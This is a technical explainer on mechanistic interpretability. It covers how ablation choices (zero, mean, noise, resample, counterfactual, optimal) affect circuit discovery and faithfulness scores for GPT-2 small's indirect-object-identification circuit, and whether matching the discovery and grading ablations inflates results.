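# Matching the Ablation Used to Find a Circuit with the One Used to Grade It: Effects on Interpretability Scores

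## What a circuit is and how ablation is used to find and grade one

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a trained neural network's behavior in terms of its internal computations. Much of their work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and a good part of it is a search for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose is responsible for a given task. They use ablation both to find a circuit and to test it. They run the model, replace an internal activation (the vector of numbers a component has computed) with another value to remove the information it carries, and measure how the output changes. The result depends in part on which replacement value they choose.

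### The transformer as a graph

A transformer language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as a numerical embedding of the token and is added to at each layer by two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers transform the vector at a single position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the residual stream is the sum of the original embedding and every output so far, and that the heads in a layer work independently, each adding its own term. A researcher can therefore change one earlier component's term in the input to a later component and leave the other terms unchanged.

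On this view the model is a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and whose edges carry one node's output to another. Because node outputs add up across layers, each node has an edge to every node downstream of it, not only to those in the next layer. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads each and, by the count in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), 32,491 edges. Ablating an edge disturbs fewer causal pathways than ablating a node, because it changes what one later component receives from the node rather than what all of them receive (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*).

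### The IOI task

The most studied circuit in a language model is the one in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* and tested the model on 100,000 such prompts. It rated the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), researchers still use the task because the answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and because experimenters can control how the names, places and objects in the template vary.

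One way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads that does roughly this. At the second "John", duplicate token heads signal that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces attention to "John". Name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The circuit also includes negative name mover heads, which make the name they attend to a less likely output, perhaps so that the model is less confident when it is wrong.

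Anyone who proposes such a circuit claims that the model would give nearly the same answers if the components outside the circuit lost their task information. Wang and colleagues made this claim only about attention heads, and they left the MLP layers untouched. To test it, they needed to estimate what a component would output without task information, so they wrote a second set of prompts with the same template but three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". No name repeats in these prompts, so nothing identifies one name as the answer.

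### What to put in place of an activation

One of the three name movers is head 9.9, the tenth head of the tenth layer (the count starts at zero). On the John and Mary prompt, its output at the last position raises the model's score for "Mary". The table lists the replacements that researchers use for that output.

| Ablation | What replaces the output of head 9.9 | What it removes | What it leaves or brings in |
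|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Everything, including the part that is the same on every prompt | Nothing |
| Mean | The head's average output over a stated set of prompts, here three-name prompts | Which name the head is copying | The fact that it is copying some name |
| Noise | The head's output after random noise on the embedding of the second "John" | An uncertain share of the information that "John" repeats | The other tokens, and possibly activations unlike any seen in training |
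| Resample | The head's output on another prompt, say an IOI prompt with the answer "Alice" | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Whatever they share, and a push towards "Alice" |
| Counterfactual (a resample ablation with a paired prompt) | The head's output on the Gary, Nora and Naomi prompt | The original names and the repetition | The sentence frame, and a push towards the new names |
| Optimal | One constant vector, trained to do the least damage to the model's output | Everything specific to the prompt | Whatever fixed signal later components tolerate best |

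Zero ablation replaces a head's output with an arbitrary value. It also removes the head's average output, which later components may rely on as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and preferred mean ablation. But the mean depends on which prompts are averaged. Every IOI prompt contains a repeated name, so an average over IOI prompts would preserve that fact and give the model part of the solution. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three different names, separately for each template to keep the grammar fixed. Miller and colleagues state the general rule that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the chosen prompts and preserve what is constant.

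It is harder to tell what noise has removed. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) scaled the noise to three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. They suspect that this kind of noise breaks the model's mechanisms by feeding its layers inputs unlike those seen in training. Weaker noise can remove too little, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that at a slightly lower noise level the model can still recover the correct answer.

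Counterfactual prompts are more precise, but an experiment that uses them can only detect components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish several prompt pairs for the IOI task. If the paired prompt repeats "Mary" instead of "John", the experiment traces the value and position of the indirect object. If it exchanges the positions of the names but not their roles, the experiment traces the value alone. If it changes all the names, the experiment detects every relevant component. Hanna and colleagues change only the second "John" to a third name, which leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally probable. All of these count as counterfactual ablation, but they test somewhat different things about a circuit.

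Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the prompt, and partial otherwise. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are total. Noise is partial because the noised activation still derives from the original prompt. Counterfactual ablation is partial because the paired prompt shares most of its tokens with the original and may reveal some of its content. They also distinguish two ways a replacement can harm the model's performance. It deletes what the component was contributing, and it may "spoof" later components by inserting false information, as when head 9.9 suddenly promotes "Alice". Optimal ablation minimizes spoofing by using the constant that gives the lowest average loss, where loss measures the gap between the outputs of the ablated and original models. No other total ablation can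 give a lower average loss, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and none of them has a lower average loss than the best one.

The difference is large in practice. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time on IOI prompts. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with the best constant, was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 88.9% of that under counterfactual ablation. The ablations also ranked the components differently. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation. A researcher who keeps the most important components will therefore keep different ones depending on the ablation, even before grading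 the circuit.

### How researchers find a circuit

In the oldest method, patching by hand, the researcher overwrites one activation, checks whether the answer gets worse, and works backwards from the output. Wang and colleagues used a refinement called path patching, which changes what a head sends to one chosen receiver while the rest of the model receives the head's original output. Every such test needs a replacement value, and they took theirs from three-name prompts. Patching the direct connection to the output caused a large drop in performance for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and a large rise for 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers.

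ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit Discovery, does the same mechanically. As described in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), it starts from the full graph and goes through the edges from output to input, replacing each edge's activation with its activation on a corrupted prompt. If the model's predictions change by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge from the circuit. The replacement value stays in place while ACDC tests the remaining edges, so it can affect which of them are kept.

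With tens of thousands of edges this is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) describe in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass through the model. The score of an edge is

(replacement activation − original activation) · (gradient of the loss with respect to that activation),

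and the method keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. The replacement enters once, in the difference. Because the gradient describes only small changes around the original activation, an edge can look unimportant merely because the loss happens to be flat at that point. Hanna and colleagues therefore proposed EAP-IG (the letters stand for integrated gradients), which averages the gradient over several points, five in their experiments, on the straight line between the corrupted and the original input. Here the choice of corrupted prompt matters twice, for the difference and for the points at which the method takes gradients.

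Other methods learn a mask over the edges. Edge Pruning, from *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024), gives each edge a number z between 0 and 1. The edge then carries z times its original activation plus (1 − z) times the corrupted one. Training adjusts these numbers to remove as many edges as possible while keeping the output close to the original, and a threshold then determines which edges to keep. Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS), from Li and Janson, instead estimates the probability that each edge belongs to the circuit and updates the estimate using randomly sampled mask values. Both methods need a replacement activation at every training step, and they can learn it along with the mask. Li and Janson consider this intractable for ACDC and EAP because the best replacement constants depend on which circuit is being considered.

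### How researchers grade a circuit

A candidate circuit is usually tested for faithfulness, which is how closely the model reproduces its original output when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The researcher runs the model on ordinary prompts, lets the circuit's edges carry their activations as usual, and replaces the activations on all other edges. The researcher must again choose what to replace them with.

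It also requires a measure of the output, m. For IOI this is commonly the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Logits are the raw scores a model assigns to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities, and the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the tokens' probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, and a prompt with exactly that value makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Components that raise both logits equally, for instance because they detect that some name should come next, leave the measure unchanged.

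Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define faithfulness as

(m(circuit) − m(everything ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(everything ablated)).

A score of 0 means that the circuit performs no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 and the circuit reaches 2.8. If the ablation uses three-name prompts, ablating everything is equivalent to running the model on a sentence that mentions neither John nor Mary, so the baseline is near 0 and faithfulness is 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. If the paired prompt instead repeats "Mary", the fully ablated model favours "John", with a logit difference of perhaps −3.5. If the circuit still reached 2.8, its faithfulness would be 6.3 / 7 = 0.9. The grading ablation can therefore change the score by affecting both the circuit's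 performance and the baseline. Not every study subtracts a baseline. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56 and so achieved 87% of its performance.

A circuit that scores above 1 does the task better than the full model, which makes it a less accurate description of that model. Suppose a researcher leaves the negative name movers out of a circuit for GPT-2 small. These heads lower the logit for "Mary", so ablating them may raise the logit difference to 4.2 and give a faithfulness of 1.2. That circuit is as far from the model as one scoring 0.8. Such omissions occur in practice, as when Conmy and colleagues could not recover the negative heads while optimising for logit difference. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two numbers over a range of circuit sizes, one that rewards high performance and one that measures the distance from 1 in either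 direction.

The main alternative to the logit difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the full model's probabilities for every possible next token with the circuit's. It is the sum, over all tokens, of p · log(p/q), where p is the full model's probability and q the circuit's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If a circuit halved the model's probabilities for both "Mary" and "John" and gave the remainder to "the", the logit difference would be unchanged, but the KL divergence would be positive. The KL divergence penalises departures in either direction, so a circuit cannot improve its score by outperforming the model. However, Heimersheim and Nanda observe that it also picks up variation unrelated to the task. Plain EAP cannot use it because, as Syed and colleagues explain, the divergence is at its minimum when nothing is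 ablated, so every gradient there is zero.

Researchers choose a replacement value twice, once for the discovery ablation used in the search and once for the grading ablation used in the test. The two ablations are matched when they are the same and mismatched otherwise. Even the IOI circuit is a mismatched case, because Wang and colleagues searched with activations from individual three-name prompts and graded with averages over such prompts. Hanna and colleagues, who grade with corrupted prompts, believed that mean ablation would yield similar results. But a search keeps whatever looks important under its own replacement, so a test that uses the same replacement may give the circuit a higher score.

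## Why matching can raise a score, and when that counts as inflation

### The argument from selection

If a search could examine every possible circuit, a matched circuit would never score below a mismatched one of the same size. Write F_a(C) for the faithfulness of a circuit C under grading ablation a, with higher values better, and let C_a be the circuit with the highest F_a among all circuits of a given size. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, state the objective of circuit discovery in this form, with F_a as the negative of the KL divergence from the full model. Now take C_b, a circuit of the same size that someone found with a different ablation, b. It was also a candidate in the first search, where at best it tied for first place. Therefore

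F_a(C_a) ≥ F_a(C_b).

The matched advantage is the left side minus the right side. With several mismatched circuits, one subtracts their average score. Exact search guarantees that the advantage is at least zero, and it is zero only if C_b also maximises F_a. The proof uses no facts about language models, so the inequality would also hold for an untrained network, whose circuits explain nothing.

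The inequality compares two circuits under one grading ablation, so it does not imply that a circuit scores highest under the ablation used to find it. That ablation, a, may be harsher than b. The inequality also requires the search and the test to use the same measure. For example, a circuit found by minimising KL divergence may have no advantage in logit difference. Where scores can exceed 1, F_a must measure how close the score is to 1.

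Nobody can run the exact search, because the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small have 2^32,491 subsets. Greedy and gradient-based methods such as ACDC and EAP only approximate it. Suppose that such a search stops at a circuit whose F_a lies ε below the best attainable value. All that remains of the guarantee is

F_a(C_a) ≥ F_a(C_b) − ε,

so the matched advantage can be negative by as much as ε. This could happen if, say, gradients were more informative under ablation b, so that a search with b found a circuit good enough to win under a as well. Nor can one assume that ε is small. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, looked for the few words of a text that best preserve a classifier's prediction when something uninformative replaces the rest. This is the same maximisation with words in place of edges.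 They designed four search algorithms for it, and only one consistently beat random search on an equal compute budget. For the methods that researchers actually use, then, both the size and the sign of the matched advantage are empirical matters. Better algorithms will not remove the problem, since a smaller ε brings the guarantee back.

Grading the circuit on prompts that the search never used guards against a circuit that fits the accidents of a small prompt set, but it doesn't remove the advantage that comes from using the same ablation in both steps. The selection argument applies to the average of F_a over all prompts of a given kind as much as to any sample of them. As the search receives more prompts, the part of the advantage that came from chance features of the sample shrinks to nothing, leaving the difference between the two circuits' true averages under ablation a. In the experiments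 of Geng and colleagues, for example, the prompts for discovery, validation and testing do not overlap, but the final test of held-out behavior still uses resample ablation. A circuit that had adapted to resampling during the search would keep that benefit on the new prompts.

### Reading a crossed table

To hold out the intervention as well, a researcher has to grade each circuit under ablations not used to find it. The table below crosses the ablation used to find each circuit with the one used to grade it. The numbers are invented, and both circuits have the same number of edges.

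| | Graded by resampling | Graded with means | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit found by resampling | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Circuit found with means | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

The selection argument compares circuits under the same grading ablation, so the relevant comparisons run down the columns. The matched circuit leads by 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 under resampling and by 0.96 − 0.92 = 0.04 under mean ablation, an average advantage of 0.12. Someone who has only the first circuit, and so only the first row, would see no sign of inflation, because the matched score (0.90) is lower than the mismatched score (0.92).

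These four scores combine three effects. Mean ablation gives higher scores than resampling, averaging 0.94 against 0.80, a difference of 0.14. The circuit found by resampling scores higher than the other circuit, averaging 0.91 against 0.83, a difference of 0.08. Matched pairs score higher than mismatched ones, averaging 0.93 against 0.81, a difference of 0.12. Along the first row, grading by resampling lowers the score by 0.14 and matching raises it by 0.12, which leaves the misleading −0.02. In the resampling column, the matched circuit is also the better one, so the difference is 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20. In the means column, the matched circuit is the worse one, so the difference is 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04. A single column therefore mixes the effect of matching with the quality of the circuits. Averaging over all columns cancels the quality differences, because each circuit is the matched one in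 one column.

That average treats a gain of 0.01 as equal under every ablation, which is only a convention. Each grading ablation has its own fully ablated baseline, and when most scores under an ablation are close to 1, there is little room for any advantage.

The table also shows that matched reporting can change which method ranks first. If a paper grades every circuit only with the ablation that found it, it reports only the diagonal, where the search that uses means leads by 0.96 to 0.90. In the row averages, the search that uses resampling leads by 0.91 to 0.83. The diagonal comparison changes the circuit and the grading ablation at the same time, and here most of the lead comes from the gentler grading ablation. Row averages avoid this problem, but they assume that both grading ablations deserve equal weight.

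Scores can differ enough between grading ablations to hide a matched advantage of this size. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) graded a 6,498-edge IOI circuit from EAP-IG whose size they had chosen by its score under resampling. It scored 0.905 under resampling and 0.987 under means. The 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues, which also came from a search with individual prompts, scored 0.644 under resampling and 0.956 under means, even though the formula subtracts a separate baseline for each ablation. These results don't show that mismatching raises scores. Means don't always give the higher score, either. In a small transformer that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, a 500-edge EAP-IG circuit scored 0.842 under resampling and 0.651 under means.

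### The same problem in image attribution

Researchers who explain image classifiers ran into this problem earlier. An attribution method scores each pixel by its influence on the network's answer. One such method, integrated gradients, works on pixels much as EAP-IG does on edges, starting from a baseline image that stands for missing information. A common test of the scores replaces the top-ranked pixels with a fill and records how quickly the network loses confidence. The fill can be the same as the baseline. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, ran such tests on 1,000 images with several baselines, including a blurred copy of the image, random noise and images from the training set. The blurred baseline did especially well when the test also blurred the removed pixels. They asked whether a noise baseline would do better when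 the test filled pixels with noise, but left that experiment to future work. They also noted that a more extensive comparison would cross all the baselines with all the corresponding fills.

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) later tested matched and mismatched combinations for a different attribution method, Shapley values. These credit each region of an image with its average effect on the prediction when it is added to various sets of other regions, so they depend on what fills the regions that are still missing. Blücher and colleagues used four fills: the average color of the dataset, a patch from a random training image, a color sampled from the image itself, and inpainting from the surrounding pixels. They computed the values with each fill and tested each result with all four. On their main measure,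 a random explanation scores 0 and the theoretical optimum is 1. The entries below show how far each combination's score is from the matched score in its column.

| Fill used to compute the values | Tested with average color | Tested with training images | Tested with sampled color | Tested with inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average color | matched | −0.0652 | −0.0066 | −0.0701 |
| Training images | −0.0010 | matched | +0.0015 | −0.0476 |
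| Sampled color | −0.0106 | −0.0609 | matched | −0.0621 |
| Inpainting | −0.0435 | −0.0724 | −0.0358 | matched |

The matched advantage is 0.018, 0.066, 0.014 and 0.060 in the four columns, or 0.040 on average. In one column, a mismatched fill scores slightly higher than the matched one. This is consistent with the selection argument, because Shapley values do not directly maximise the test score. Under inpainting, the matched Shapley values score 0.47 and the worst mismatched ones 0.40, while layer-wise relevance propagation, the best method outside the Shapley family, scores 0.35. Matching therefore affected the scores but did not determine which method won. These results are for explanations in terms of image regions, so they do not estimate the advantage for circuits.

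### Two readings of a matched advantage

If a crossed table for circuits shows a matched advantage, the search may have fitted the circuit to side effects of the replacement. For example, in a resampling search on the IOI task, replaced heads might keep promoting stray names such as "Alice", and the search might keep a head because it suppresses them. That head raises the score whenever the test also resamples, but it contributes nothing to the answer in the intact model, where there are no stray names to suppress. Geng and colleagues warn that a circuit can score higher because it suits the replaced activations, even though it is no closer to the mechanism that the intact model uses. They call the circuit's altered surroundings "context distortion".

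*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) makes a stronger version of this argument for text classifiers. A test that deletes words and measures the change in output is itself an attribution method. If it deletes one word at a time, it is identical to leave-one-out, one of the basic methods it might be used to evaluate. The paper argues that such a test measures the similarity between two attribution methods instead of faithfulness. If the same applies to circuits, a matched score would measure how consistent the search is with itself.

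Selection guarantees that C_a scores at least as well as its rivals, but not that any of them scores well. If 1% of a model's edges reproduce its output while the other 99% carry resampled activations, that is still a substantive fact about the model, and no choice of search procedure could have made it true. Matching does cast doubt on the comparison with other circuits, and on the inference from "reproduces the output under this ablation" to "is how the model does the task".

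On the other reading, the mismatched score was never the right standard. Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation helps define the task. Before GPT-2 small can choose between "Mary" and "John", something in it has to determine that a name should come next. If the IOI circuit should include that mechanism, they recommend zero ablation, which deletes the signal that a name is due and forces the circuit to recompute it. If the circuit only has to pick the right name once a name is due, they recommend mean ablation over prompts that all call for a name, which leaves the signal in place. On this view, a set of prompts has no best circuit until one also specifies an ablation. They support this claim with small compiled models whose mechanism is known.

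An example from Niels and Iván, two participants in the 2023–24 winter cohort of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, shows how this produces a matched advantage without any mistake. In their example, part of a network gives the same non-zero output on every prompt of the task. If a circuit leaves that part out, its faithfulness is likely to be very bad under zero ablation and very good under resampling, because the resampled value is identical to the original. A search that resamples will therefore drop the constant part without lowering faithfulness, while a search that uses zeros must keep it. Each circuit is correct for the ablation used to find it. The mismatch should hurt the circuit found by resampling more, since it fails badly under zeros, whereas the circuit found with zeros loses under resampling only because it uses some of its edges on the constant part.

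Linear models provide the best support for this second reading. Let a model's output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, where the x's are pixel values and the w's are fixed weights. Setting pixel i to zero changes the output by −wᵢxᵢ, so the right ranking of pixels depends on weight times value. Adding noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 changes the output by wᵢ/2 on average, so the right ranking depends on the weight alone. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove the corresponding result for attribution methods in *Back to the Baseline*. When pixels are set to zero, the optimal methods on a standard deletion test include integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input. When uniform noise is used, the optimal methods rank pixels by the gradient itself. A linear model still yields a matched advantage, even though it has no interactions between pixels for a replacement to disturb and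 its mechanism is fully visible. A matched advantage is therefore not, by itself, evidence of inflation.

The idea that each ablation defines its own task has limits. If it always held, no mismatched grade could count against a circuit, and faithfulness would no longer be useful for testing explanations. By the rule Miller and colleagues give, mean and resample ablation over the same prompts delete the same information, and to that extent they test the same thing. If the rest of the network were linear, they would also give the same average logit difference, because a linear function of an average equals the average of the function. When a circuit does well under one and badly under the other, the cause must therefore be how later components respond to the particular values they receive. One could argue that resampling also tests whether the circuit can withstand a push towards another name.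 That is a fair test of robustness, but it is hard to see it as part of the IOI task, since the intact model never receives such a push from its own activations.

Whether a matched advantage counts as inflation therefore depends on what the researcher claims. Suppose the claim is only that these edges select the right name when averages over three-name prompts replace all the other edges. A low score under resampling does not refute this, because the claim does not cover other ablations. If the researcher claims instead that these edges are the circuit GPT-2 small uses for IOI, the score is inflated to the extent that it would fall under another ablation that removes the same information.

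### Telling the readings apart

An experiment could test this directly by running the search once with mean ablation and once with resampling, using the same set of prompts and a fixed circuit size, then grading each circuit with both ablations. If circuits still score higher when graded with the ablation used to find them, the advantage cannot come from a difference in the information removed, and side effects become the likelier explanation. A comparison between zero and mean ablation is much harder to interpret, because the two differ in the information they remove as well as in the values they insert.

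Where the information does differ, the interpretation of Miller and colleagues can be tested. It might be that a circuit found with mean ablation scores badly under zero ablation because it lacks the "a name is due" signal. Anyone who holds this view should be able to predict which components carry that signal. Adding them to the circuit should close most of the gap, and adding equally many other components should not. If the gap closes only after adding components that make no difference to the task in the intact model, the circuit lacked protection against the ablation, and a difference in task doesn't explain the low score.

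Criteria other than faithfulness can also help identify inflation. Zhang and colleagues checked whether circuits repeat the model's mistakes. Under mean ablation, the 26-head IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 and agreed with GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. Under resampling, its faithfulness fell to 0.644, but its agreement on the errors rose to 40.6%. Part of that rise may be mechanical, because with only two names to choose from, a circuit that errs more often will match more of the model's errors. Even so, the higher faithfulness score did not come with closer imitation of the model's errors. If a matched circuit scored higher than other circuits on faithfulness but not on reproducing errors, that would be some evidence of inflation, though not conclusive, because the circuit's errors are also measured under an ablation.

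A researcher can also judge a circuit by putting it to use. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a software toolkit for circuit research and covers experiments that used circuits to decide which parts of a model to prune (permanently remove). In the clearest case, faithfulness computed by patching was negatively correlated with how well the model kept its performance, and the sign of the correlation changed from task to task. When the researchers instead quantized the model (stored its weights at lower precision), another faithfulness score did predict the outcome. *CircuitKIT* attributes this to that score's intervention resembling quantization error. Outside criteria are thus interventions too, and a score may best predict the uses that resemble its ablation. If a circuit's advantage under matched ablation disappears in every such use, that advantage is a poor reason to prefer the circuit.

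An argument by Hase and colleagues suggests one more test, though it would take a lot of compute. They hold that an explanation should depend on what a model has learned from data, not on accidents such as its random initial weights. Replacing parts of an input can break this rule. Suppose a model learns to classify the sentiment of single words, and an explanation replaces the word with a special mask token that never occurred in that training. The model's output for the mask, and therefore the explanation, then depends largely on the model's state before that training and on the training settings. For circuits, one could train several copies of a model from different random seeds and compare their crossed tables. If the copies solved the task equally well and by similar means, but the matched advantage varied widely between them, side effects would be a likely cause.

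Hase and colleagues also propose adding inputs with randomly replaced words to the training data, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar to the model. This lowered their classifiers' accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average. If similar training on ablated activations shrank the advantage from matching, at least part of that advantage would have come from the activations being unfamiliar. However, the retrained network is a different model and may do the task with a different circuit.

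## Experiments that change the ablation used for discovery

Matching can affect scores only if changing the discovery ablation changes the circuit. If two searches return the same edges, their circuits get the same score under every grading ablation, so the matched advantage is zero.

### Noise against swapped tokens

Zhang and Nanda made what they believe is the first systematic comparison, using two ways of corrupting a prompt. They either added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key tokens or swapped those tokens for similar ones, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in". They then did the reverse of ablation, restoring the original activation of one component at a time in the corrupted run and measuring how far the model recovered the right answer.

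In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, they looked for the MLP layers that recall facts such as where the Eiffel Tower is. They used 145 pairs of prompts and restored five adjacent layers at once, at the last token of the subject's name. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they corrupted the prompts with noise, but the peak hardly stood out when they swapped tokens. When they restored other numbers of layers, the peak was always two to five times as high with noise as with swapped tokens. A researcher who used only noise would therefore have had much stronger evidence that factual recall happens in a narrow band of layers. But in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, swapping the numbers in addition and subtraction problems gave the sharper peak, by a factor of up to four, and the two corruptions nearly agreed on multiplication.

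On the IOI task, Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John", either with noise or by swapping it for "Mary". They counted a head as detected if restoring it had an effect at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. When they measured effects by logit difference, each corruption detected one of the three name movers, three of the four S-inhibition heads, both negative name movers and one of the two induction heads, which help identify the repeated name. The counts differed only by one duplicate token head, which noise detected and swapping missed. The results differed more when they measured the probability of the right answer instead. Swapping detected one name mover and three S-inhibition heads, while noise detected no name movers and two S-inhibition heads.

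The choice of tokens to corrupt made a bigger difference. Zhang and Nanda also tried corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John". With logit difference as the metric, noise and swapping then detected the same five heads, which were all three name movers and both negative name movers. Neither method detected any S-inhibition head. Two researchers who both report "noise ablation" but corrupt different tokens can therefore find sets of heads that differ more than those found by two researchers who corrupt the same tokens, one with noise and the other by swapping.

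The corruptions' results differed more on the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. Zhang and Nanda describe the two sets of detected heads as mostly disjoint. When measured by logit difference, the two lists contain ten heads in total and share three.

Zhang and Nanda base their suspicion that noise breaks the model's mechanisms on three observations from the IOI task:

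- Head 0.10 normally helps by signalling that "John" has occurred before. Under noise, its attention to the first "John" largely disappeared, and by some measures the head appeared to harm performance.
- On ordinary prompts the name movers give "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. Swapping preserved this pattern with the names exchanged. Under noise, the attention split into 0.26 for "Mary" and 0.21 for "John".
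- Restoring the S-inhibition heads after a swap recovered the whole of the original logit difference (1.04 on a scale where 1 is full recovery). After noise, the same repair recovered only 0.49.

The split in attention is weak evidence, because a model that merely lacked information about which name was repeated might also split its attention between the names. The failed repair is better evidence, because if noise had only deleted the signal that the S-inhibition heads carry, restoring it should have worked about as well as it did after a swap. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative. They recommend swapping tokens, and using noise only when a prompt has no suitable replacement of the same length.

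These experiments show that the ablation used for discovery can change which components look important. Zhang and Nanda ranked components but did not assemble them into circuits and grade the circuits.

### Corrupted prompts against means

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how stable circuit discovery is by varying the prompts, the ablation and other settings, sometimes several at once, and comparing the resulting circuits. They used EAP and its variants on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were IOI, greater-than, and subject–verb agreement, in which the model must choose the verb form that fits a singular or plural noun.

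They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no edges. They measured performance by circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit gives a different answer from the full model.

One experiment varied the strength of Gaussian noise in GPT-2 small over nine values from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits, measured by the Jaccard index, had the largest standard deviation relative to its mean at a strength of about 0.2. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the important components shift as the noise grows. This evidence is indirect, because a peak in variability does not measure how much the circuits found with weak noise overlap with those found with strong noise.

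In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues switched the ablation in EAP-IG from corrupted prompts to means. They report how much each circuit overlaps with the median circuit from seven settings. When either the corrupted-prompt circuit or the mean circuit is itself the median, the figure reported for the other is the overlap between the two. The table lists the six cases where this happens. For comparison, its last column gives the average overlap between circuits when only the sample of prompts changed.

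| Model and task | Edges, corrupted prompts | Edges, means | Overlap | Error, corrupted prompts | Error, means | Overlap across prompt samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 20 | 20 | 1.000 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 7 | 5 | 0.714 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, agreement | 26 | 26 | 1.000 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
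| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, greater-than | 16 | 28 | 0.571 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, agreement | 25 | 24 | 0.960 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Switching the ablation used for discovery changed the circuits less than one might expect, and three of the six pairs are identical. In the other three, the sizes and overlaps imply that the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. For example, 16 shared edges out of 28 give an overlap of 0.571. The search seems to have ranked the edges in much the same order each time but stopped at a different point. Drawing a new sample of prompts changed the circuit more than switching the ablation did in five of the six cases, and neither change had any effect in the sixth.

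Méloux and colleagues emphasise a much lower overlap, 0.086, for the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned model. That comparison changed the ablation from means to corrupted prompts, but it also took the median of edge scores over prompts instead of their sum. With only the ablation changed, the overlap was 0.571.

The kind of mean used for ablation also mattered. Using a separate mean for each token position, instead of a single mean for all positions, produced a circuit for the greater-than task that shared only 14 edges with the 28-edge circuit in the table. Its error was 0.41, compared with 0.19 for the circuit found with a single mean.

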